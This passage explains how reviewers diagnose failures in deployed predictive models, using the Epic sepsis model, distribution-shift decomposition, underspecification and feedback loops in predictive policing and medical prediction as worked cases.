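
Testing on external data means running the unchanged model on cases from somewhere else. If accuracy falls, reviewers know that something did not transfer, but the cause could be a difference in the patients, the equipment or the way doctors record the diagnosis. Good accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the cue it relies on may be present at every hospital.

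Masking hides part of the input. Maguolo and Nanni (2021), in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The results were similar to those from whole images, so the datasets contained strong cues outside the lungs. But the success of a network trained on masked images does not prove that one trained on whole images used the same cues. Reviewers can instead mask the images given to the original network, but its answers may then be poor because it was not trained on images like these. Masking also works best for cues in one place. In the insurance study, covering one patch of the image at a time did not reveal a single location for the signal.

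In a counterfactual test by editing, reviewers change a single cue and see whether the model's output changes, as the journalists did with everyone's recorded gender in Rotterdam. This is usually the most direct test, because reviewers can run it on the exact model in use. Tables are easy to edit, though some edits produce impossible people, such as a pregnant man. It is harder to be sure that only one thing changed in an edited image.

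### What feature attribution can prove

Feature-attribution methods divide a model's score among its inputs. For an image, they usually produce a heat map of the pixels with the most influence. In the maps made by both Zech's and DeGrave's teams, some of the bright areas lay on markers at the edge of the image, which is a good reason to run an editing test on the markers.

A heat map is much worse at ruling a shortcut out, because it shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties mattered. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to signs of infection there or to the grain that one hospital's scanner leaves on every part of the picture.

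Some saliency maps depend little on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values and found that certain methods still produced nearly the same map, though others passed this check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) trained networks with known shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. They generally did not, especially when the cue was something like a slight blur. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not rely on one.

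Attribution is exact for models that add up separate contributions, like the readable pneumonia model. Even then, it describes only the model's arithmetic, and reviewers need knowledge from outside the model to judge whether a contribution is dangerous.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used data from each patient's record to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

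Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it caught only 183 who had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

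In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but it would also have missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on any threshold.

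Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought the main problem was the target, for two reasons given in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not say that Epic had miscalculated.

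A target like that also creates a shortcut. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Anyone who saw those orders could predict which patients would soon have a sepsis diagnosis without knowing anything about the illness. A model that used this shortcut would also pass a test at almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere treat patients they are worried about.

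Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this by changing which scores they counted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
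|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model was no better than chance. About 5 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same as the rate among all patients. The first row makes a changed world less likely to explain the poor results, since the model did at least as well at Michigan, when late scores also counted, as Epic had reported elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the definitions of sepsis differed.

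The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may also partly reflect how little information the record contains early in a stay. The median number of orders on file was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything clinicians had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Perhaps more than half of Epic's loss therefore came from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest from its reliance on orders.

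Kamran and colleagues accordingly blame a combination of the two. The drop was largest when they excluded scores after blood cultures, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis, and smallest when they excluded scores after fluids. This pattern fits the shortcut. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that her team suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The study did not run the more direct test of deleting the orders from patients' records and rerunning Epic's model on them.

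University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance also varied between hospitals, in a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. Published AUCs for the model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that range comes from differences between hospitals and some from researchers' choices about which scores to count.

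### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new model uses an international definition called Sepsis-3, which Epic said had not existed when it developed the first one. The definition dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

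*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Across the four systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, it typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted.

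This is good evidence that the new model depends much less on doctors' suspicions. It can't show which change was responsible, because Epic replaced the target, the inputs and the type of model together, and all four health systems had also tuned the new version to their own patients.

The target still depends on clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated are not counted as cases, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. They also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

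The definition of sepsis can affect whether a test detects the shortcut. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that excluding scores made after clinicians ordered cultures and intravenous antibiotics slightly lowered a model's AUC under Medicare's definition, but not under two others.

False alarms remain common with the new version. A hospital would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

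### When accuracy falls over time

A model can also be sound at launch and get worse later. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied this using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They could not obtain Epic's first model, so they built their own from the kinds of input it was known to use. They trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested both on later patients.

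In October 2015, the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, ICD-10. A model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues retrained both models without the code-based inputs and kept the other settings the same. The table gives the AUC of each version.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
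| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

Removing the codes cut the neural network's loss from 0.204 to 0.045, so the switch in codes was clearly the main cause. Removing them made no difference to logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 either way. Because the same change in the hospital's records badly hurt one model and barely affected another trained on the same patients, "the codes changed" is an incomplete explanation unless the model is named too.

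Something else must explain the remaining decline. The researchers found that staff were taking fewer samples for laboratory cultures in the first ten hours of intensive care, and that the average recorded onset of sepsis had moved from 9 hours to 12. The Sepsis-3 label depends partly on when staff take samples, so patients may have fallen ill at the same time as before but received the label later. Clinicians suggested that the hospital's mergers and partnerships had changed its patients and practices, but nobody tested that explanation. These results come from replicas, so they do not measure the decline of Epic's product. A hospital that retrained its model regularly might also have avoided much of the decline.

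Changes like the new codes are easy to miss because the software keeps running. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, e-commerce and other industries. Teams often watch for changes in their data, but they cannot tell from a change's size whether it came from a failed processing job, a sales campaign or a real shift in customers' behaviour. The true outcomes may take months to arrive. A reviewer should therefore rule out broken software before concluding that the world has changed, and check whether the system's own decisions changed the data.

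### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Once reviewers have confirmed that accuracy has fallen, they can estimate how much of the fall came from each of two kinds of change. The mix of cases, P(X), may have changed, so that more of them are of the kinds the model always predicted less accurately. Or the relation between the facts and the outcome, P(Y|X), may have changed, so that people with the same facts on file now have different outcomes than before.

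Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's model makes the following errors:

| | Share of patients, year 1 | Error rate, year 1 | Share of patients, year 5 | Error rate, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 80% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Long-stay patients | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The overall error rate rose 16 points, from 14 percent in year 1 to 30 percent in year 5. If only the mix had changed, the rate would have been 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 percent, so a reviewer who starts with the mix would attribute 6 points to it and the other 10 to the relation. A reviewer could equally start with the relation. With year 1's mix and year 5's error rates, the rate would have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent, so that reviewer would attribute 4 points to the relation and 12 to the mix.

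Both calculations are correct. They give different results because the hospital has more long-stay patients and the model is now less accurate for each of them, so each change increases the effect of the other.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *"Why did the Model Fail?"*, handle this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the changes, and a reviewer averages how much each one adds across every possible order. In the example, this gives 9 points to the mix and 7 to the relation. The method can handle more than two changes, such as separate shifts in patients' ages, in their illnesses at a given age, and in the tests doctors order for a given illness. The reviewer needs a causal diagram of how the data arise to define these changes, and a wrong diagram can make the division misleading. Averaging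 is also a convention for dividing up the interaction, so it does not establish that the mix actually caused 9 points.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address another difficulty. If year 5 includes a kind of patient that the hospital never saw in year 1, nobody knows how the model would have done on such patients back then. The effect of a new relation can be measured only among cases that occur in both periods. The researchers therefore define a shared population S, which gives the most weight to cases common in both. With P for the old data, Q for the new, and R(x) for the model's average error on cases with facts x, the increase in error is the sum of three terms:

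- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the old mix to the shared one
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of the new relation on shared cases
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one, including cases that were rare or absent before

To find the shared cases, reviewers train a second model to predict from the facts alone whether a case is old or new. They give more weight to the cases it cannot classify, because those cases belong to both periods. In the hospital example, about 68 percent of the shared population are emergency patients, and the three terms come to 2.3, 6.3 and 7.3 points. The second term is the effect of the relation, and the other two together give the effect of the mix, about 9.7 points. Both figures are close to the Shapley result.

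The likely repair depends on which term is large. If it is the first, the hospital may be able to retrain on its old data with more weight on the hard cases. If it is the middle term, the hospital usually has to collect new outcomes or find a fact that the model lacks. If it is the last, the hospital needs data on the new kinds of patient.

Cai and colleagues tried this on census data. A model trained in West Virginia to predict who had a job was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent without any training data from Maryland.

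In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to the mix, mainly to the last term, and adding older people to the training data raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

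The researchers created these shifts themselves, so they could check the answers, which a reviewer of a real failure usually can't do. The education example shows that the split depends on which facts are recorded. Maryland had a different mix of education levels, but the data didn't include education, so the difference appeared as a new relation between the remaining facts and employment. A changed relation may therefore mean that people behave differently, that staff record the outcome differently, or that the mix of people changed in a way nobody recorded.

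An average can also hide who was affected. In the hospital example, emergency patients saw no change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes SHIFT, which searches for subgroups with a large loss and then tests which facts explain the loss. An expert has to choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest loss worth reporting, which makes it harder to pick out a striking subgroup after seeing the results.

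### Why a test score cannot settle the question

Even a high test score can't rule out a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested neural networks on patients from all years mixed together, the network with diagnosis codes scored 0.787 and the one without scored 0.783. A reviewer couldn't tell from these scores that relying on the codes could be disastrous if the coding system changed.

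D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model fitted to early case counts. Suppose each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and recovers at a rate of 0.1 a day, or infects 0.6 and recovers at a rate of 0.4. Cases grow at the same rate at first, because 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 are both 0.2, so more precise early counts would not help a forecaster choose between the two versions. But each early case leads to 3 more in the first version and 1.5 in the second, so the epidemic eventually reaches about 94 percent of the population in the first and about 58 percent in the second.

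The researchers found the same thing in trained networks. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that graded eye disease from retinal photographs also matched one another on held-out images but diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

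This gives reviewers another reason to save the exact version of the model. If the contractor retrains the damp model on the same data and the new copy does not rely on the boilers, the copy that sent inspectors to dry flats may still have done so. Studies of replicas have the same weakness, although Yang and colleagues reduced it by averaging three training runs.

Underspecification does little harm when a model's future cases are like its test cases, because models that do equally well on the test will also do equally well in use. When future cases may differ, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on altered or unusual cases chosen to reflect what matters in practice. The council could hold back every flat with a new boiler and see how well the model ranks them, but someone would first have to suspect that the boilers were a problem.

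## How are feedback loops traced?

A model's own decisions can also change its data, as when the council's contractor retrains the damp model on logs from the flats the model selected for inspection. To confirm a suspected feedback loop, reviewers have to show that the system's decisions affect what gets recorded and that someone then uses those records to retrain or evaluate the system. Inspections create no loop if the contractor keeps training on tenants' complaints and the visits don't affect who complains.

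### What a decision can change

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted loops by the part of the process that the decision changes:

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | A voice assistant understands non-native speakers poorly, so they stop using it and new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
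| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A company learns how well candidates perform only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result itself | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score, which lenders use for the next decision |

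Sampling and model loops change which cases are observed. The hiring example involves selective labels, with the model now selecting the cases. The same happened when Rotterdam's welfare model picked people whom the city then added to the training data. Individual and feature loops can also arise when people deliberately respond to the model, for example by raising their credit score without becoming more able to repay.

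A reviewer needs to know the type of feedback loop because it affects the repair. The company could hire a few candidates at random to learn what its model gets wrong about the people it rejects. Randomly sampling past loans would not help the bank, because its records correctly show that the borrowers defaulted but don't show that some of them would have repaid at a lower interest rate.

Feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, and one system can contain several that work in opposite directions. For example, a police patrol may discover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, which makes an area look more dangerous, but it may also deter offenders, which makes the area look safer.

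### The Oakland simulation

Researchers have studied loops most closely in predictive policing, the use of software to decide where officers patrol. PredPol, an American company founded in 2012, sold a system that divides a city into boxes 500 feet across and marks the riskiest ones for each shift. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in a box at time t:

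λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes there. Each earlier crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The sum can include only crimes the police know about, so a patrol that discovers more crimes can raise the prediction for the place it visited.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how PredPol's published algorithm would handle unrepresentative records by running it on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use independently of where police had looked, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents who match the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents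 had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each part of the city. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The gap in the original data was enough to produce this often-quoted result without a feedback loop, since the simulated patrols had no effect on the records.

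In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop by increasing recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in later predictions. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm predicted that crime was increasingly concentrated in the targeted areas. Only the extra crimes differed between the two runs, so they caused the change. But the 20 percent was an assumption, and nobody had measured how many more drug crimes an additional patrol in Oakland would find.

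The Markup (2021), a news outlet, pointed out that the study also did not examine any predictions that police had used. PredPol told Mic that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. That answers the objection about arrests but not the one about drug crimes. The simulation is good evidence of what the algorithm would do with drug records, but much weaker evidence about burglaries, which victims usually report themselves.

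### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to explain why patrols concentrate. Imagine an urn with one ball for each incident on file, coloured by district. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds an incident, add another ball of the same colour.

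Suppose a patrol finds an incident 20 percent of the time in North and 10 percent of the time in South, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. If patrols were split in proportion to these rates, two thirds would go to North. The table shows what happens instead, ignoring chance variation.

| Patrols so far | North's incidents on file | South's incidents on file | Chance that the next patrol goes to North |
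|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 1,600 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 5,850 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

North's share passes two thirds and keeps rising towards 100 percent. After 250 patrols, North gets twice as many patrols as South, and each North patrol is twice as likely to find an incident, so the file gains new incidents from North four times as fast. The file therefore exaggerates the real two-to-one difference, and it determines where the next patrols go.

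Ensign and colleagues show that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 11 and 10 percent. But the 11 percent district would need more than 300 billion incidents on file before it received 90 percent of patrols, by the same approximation as in the table and with each district again starting from ten balls.

When districts are that similar, old records and early luck affect the split of patrols far more than the slow drift does. If the rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. One district could receive nine in ten patrols indefinitely because officers happened to find something there in the first few days.

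The researchers' Oakland figures show how much the starting records affect patrol allocation. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one district, 379 in a second and 7 in a third. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should get 56.7 percent of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0 percent when paired with the third. An urn filled from the police records initially gives it 62 and 99 percent, respectively, and these shares then tend to move further from the correct ones.

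The correction gives less weight to incidents from heavily patrolled districts. Before adding a ball, the modified procedure draws a second one and records the new incident only if the second ball is the other colour. Suppose North has 80 percent of the balls. Out of 100 patrols, 80 go to North and find 16 incidents, and 20 go to South and find 2, a ratio of eight to one. The procedure keeps 20 percent of North's incidents and 80 percent of South's, or 3.2 and 1.6 on average. This two-to-one ratio matches the real ratio of incident rates, so North's share of patrols settles at two thirds.

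Residents report incidents regardless of where patrols go. In the model, these reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it unless the correction is applied.

The correction also assumes that patrols find crime but do not prevent it, and it needs accurate records of how likely each district was to get a patrol. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) question whether the correction suits newer systems that also use information police do not collect on patrol, such as the weather, holidays and the locations of liquor shops. Some of these researchers work for SoundThinking, which sells such a system. SoundThinking's system relies mainly on crimes that citizens report, and limits repeat visits with a 15-minute timer and a temporary block on boxes that officers have just patrolled.

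Citizens' reports also have gaps, and giving less weight to crimes that patrols find would not fix them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

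Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate PredPol's algorithm and ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends police to places with many past crimes, over 300 simulated days in eight settings. Patrols became more concentrated under both methods. PredPol had the smaller gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings, but the researchers concluded that it amplified bias faster. In some settings the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. A reviewer therefore can't assume that removing the algorithm would remove the loop, or that a loop will harm the same group in every city.

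### Evidence from real patrols

Brantingham and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received one of two maps at random, with 20 boxes marked by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the marked boxes were about twice as high on algorithm days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

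This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately change who was arrested, compared with the analysts, but poor evidence about feedback loops. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any crimes that patrols uncovered went into a shared set of records and could influence both later maps. A slowly growing bias could therefore affect both kinds of day and leave no difference between them. The algorithm also used only reports of burglary and car theft, and Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if police use data on arrests or on crimes that depend more on officers' discretion. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

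Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) came closer to measuring a loop. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. The old version kept choosing boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could compare the boxes it chose before the change, when police received them, with similar boxes it chose afterward, while allowing for overlap with the new version's choices.

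Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, compared with an average of 0.49, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents were more willing to call when police were near. Traffic incidents, which police mostly record when they stop someone, also appeared to increase, though the evidence was weaker.

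PredPol used both the serious crimes and the gunshot calls to choose later boxes, so the same deployment could have created feedback in opposite directions. Fewer recorded burglaries would lower a box's future score, and more gunshot calls would raise it. The fall was larger than the rise, so patrolling a box probably made it look safer overall, though that depends on how the software weighted each type of crime. Jabri did not follow the predictions through repeated rounds.

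The patrols still affected racial groups differently. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. A department that used arrests as an input would carry that difference into later predictions.

Deterrence also makes accuracy harder to check, because when a patrol prevents a predicted burglary, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. The deterrence Jabri measured, roughly 30 percent, could explain only a small part of that mismatch.

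Disparities in real predictions are better documented than feedback loops. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports that, across more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions, the neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it did not. That pattern could come from a feedback loop, gaps in the original records, or real differences in crime. Many departments have since dropped such software as a standalone product, so reviewers may have few chances to follow a deployment for several years.

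### When retraining stops changing the model

Policing is one example of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data it produces:

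θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here Z is a case, consisting of its facts and outcome, and ℓ measures the error of the model's prediction. If a company uses a stable model, collects the resulting data and retrains, it gets the same model back.

A version of the paper's coin-flipping example shows why stability is not enough. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it predicted a 50 percent risk of default for everyone and charged them all the same interest, 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would default. For every 10 points the bank raises its prediction for the first group above 50 percent, higher interest adds 2 points to that group's default rate. Predictions below 50 percent for the second group lower its interest and reduce its default rate in the same proportion.

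The bank starts by predicting that 50 percent of all borrowers will default, and sees 70 percent of the first group default. It retrains, predicts 70 percent for that group, raises the interest rate and sees 74 percent default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 74.8 percent, then 74.96, and settles at 75. The bank's prediction is now exactly right, and more retraining changes nothing. But 5 in every 100 borrowers in the first group default only because of the interest they pay.

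The bank could reduce its average squared error further by predicting default rates of 83 percent for the first group and 17 percent for the second. Those predictions would be wrong, since about 77 and 23 percent would default. But the more extreme interest rates would make the borrowers' behaviour easier to predict, which would lower the error by more than the wrong predictions raised it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the least error on the data that results from its own use. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and in this example the optimal model causes more defaults in the first group than the stable one does.

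Repeated retraining does not always converge to a stable model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) shows that it must converge when ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly a change in the model changes the data, γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how abruptly the error measure responds to changes. If the model's influence on the data is stronger than this, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

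Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the model does not influence some part of the target, such as an item's intrinsic quality, suitably restrained retraining moves towards that part, even when the model's influence on the target is much larger. The paper extends the idea to language models trained on text that models wrote. This should reassure a reviewer only if the uninfluenced part is worth predicting. In the council's case, that part could be tenants' willingness to complain, which would be a bad measure of damp.

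### Medical predictions that come true

A harmful model can look more accurate after a hospital starts using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects, so it builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. Without the treatment they die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look correct.

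With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and their deaths raise the model's AUC by widening the difference between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations over a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The theory applies to a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or nobody. Doctors do follow the practice it describes, though, using the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

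The opposite can happen too. If a model finds patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them effective drugs, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate. Within the paper's simple case, a reviewer who knows the earlier policy and the new one can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Before the model | Patients who get treatment under the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
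|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | High risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment might also explain some disappointing results, such as the low AUC that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's first sepsis model. A reviewer testing this explanation would first check whether staff saw the alerts during the study and changed their treatment because of them. More direct evidence supports another explanation, which is that the model relied on doctors' orders.

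Calibration is more informative here than AUC. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model's prediction of 40 percent for patients with fast-growing tumours was accurate at first, but only 20 percent of them survived once the hospital stopped treating them. A reviewer could see from that gap that something had changed. The paper proves that, in its simple case, a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have affected outcomes, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment had no effect.

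Retraining on the new records would remove the warning, because the model would learn to predict 20 percent survival, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20 percent of these patients would survive. The model would then be accurate, calibrated and stable, and only the records from before its launch would show that survival used to be twice as high.

### Tests for a loop

The easiest test is often to compare the system's predictions with data it did not influence, such as records from before launch. Lum and Isaac used a health survey for this purpose. Old records cost little, but they go out of date, and treatments or patients may have changed for reasons unrelated to the system. A new survey avoids that problem but takes money and time. A voluntary survey is seldom unethical, but people may hide illegal behaviour, and researchers who promised confidentiality could not pass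 individual answers to the police or a welfare office.

Randomly withholding the system's decisions gives stronger evidence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or clinics, chosen at random, have access to the model and others do not. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients is the model's effect. To detect a loop, the trial must also continue through several rounds of retraining, with separate records for each group so that one group's decisions don't enter the other's data. Such a trial requires many clinics or police districts and perhaps years of work, and people in one group go without any benefit the system provides.

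Such a trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the model helps and staff without it can still use their own judgement. Doctors could not ethically send asthma patients with pneumonia home at random, because that would withhold a treatment known to work. A welfare office might be able to choose some of its routine checks at random, but it could not lawfully refuse payments at random to people entitled to them.

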